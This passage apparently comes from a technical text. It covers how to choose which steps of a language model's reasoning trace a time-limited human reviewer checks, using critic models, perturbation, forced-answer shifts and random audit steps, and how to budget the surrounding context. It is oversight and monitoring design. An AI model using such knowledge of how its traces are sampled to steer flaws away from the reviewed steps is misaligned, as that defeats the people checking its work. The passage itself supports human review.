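| Places | Chosen by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Critics with different tasks, earliest flagged step first | Critics find many errors in labelled solutions. The number four is a judgement. |
| 2 | Adversarial perturbation | It beat entropy when reviewers could see the top 10% of sentences. Two steps out of 500 is a much harder test. |
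| 1 | Largest change in the model's forced answers | Judgement. It may expose an assumption such as the one about stock. |
| 1 | First step where a second model's continuation leads to a different answer | Judgement. The idea has worked with game-playing agents, but is untested on reasoning traces. |
| 2 | Random choice | The audit needs random steps. The number two is a judgement. |

If two signals select the same step, the second can contribute its next choice instead. Critics get the most places partly because they can explain an objection, and partly because one of them can work backwards from the order without reading the trace. An outside reviewer without the model's weights would have to fill the two perturbation places another way, perhaps with steps that the model later expressed doubt about.

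The two random steps will hardly ever help with this trace. If a flawed step is not among the other eight, the chance that a random one hits it is about 0.4%. But over 150 traces, the random steps add up to the 300 needed for the audit. A second person should recheck these steps without time pressure, because a hurried reviewer will miss flaws that a careful auditor would find.

Context takes up more of the reading budget than the selected steps. Ten steps of 40 words each come to 400 words. Lee and colleagues found that a step draws on between 1.3 and 2 earlier ones on average. If each selected step comes with two earlier ones, the total is 1,200 words, which takes the pharmacist all five minutes to read and leaves no time to check the sums. With one earlier step each, she reads 800 words and has about ten seconds to think about each selected step. Ten steps are therefore probably too many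 for five minutes, and a team might do better with six steps and enough context.

The tool also has to select which earlier steps to show. One way to find links between steps is to block attention to a sentence and measure the effect on later ones. Lee and colleagues compared the resulting scores with their own map of which step uses which. The scores did not match the map significantly better than picking the nearest earlier steps did. Finding the nearest steps takes no extra computation, so they are a sensible default, with the request always on screen.

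The allocation should change as evidence comes in. If the steps chosen by perturbation contain no confirmed errors in 150 traces, while the critics' fifth choices are often wrong, the critics should get the perturbation places. After a change of model, the team could temporarily raise the number of randomly chosen steps from two per trace to four, which would complete a new 300-step audit after 75 traces instead of 150.
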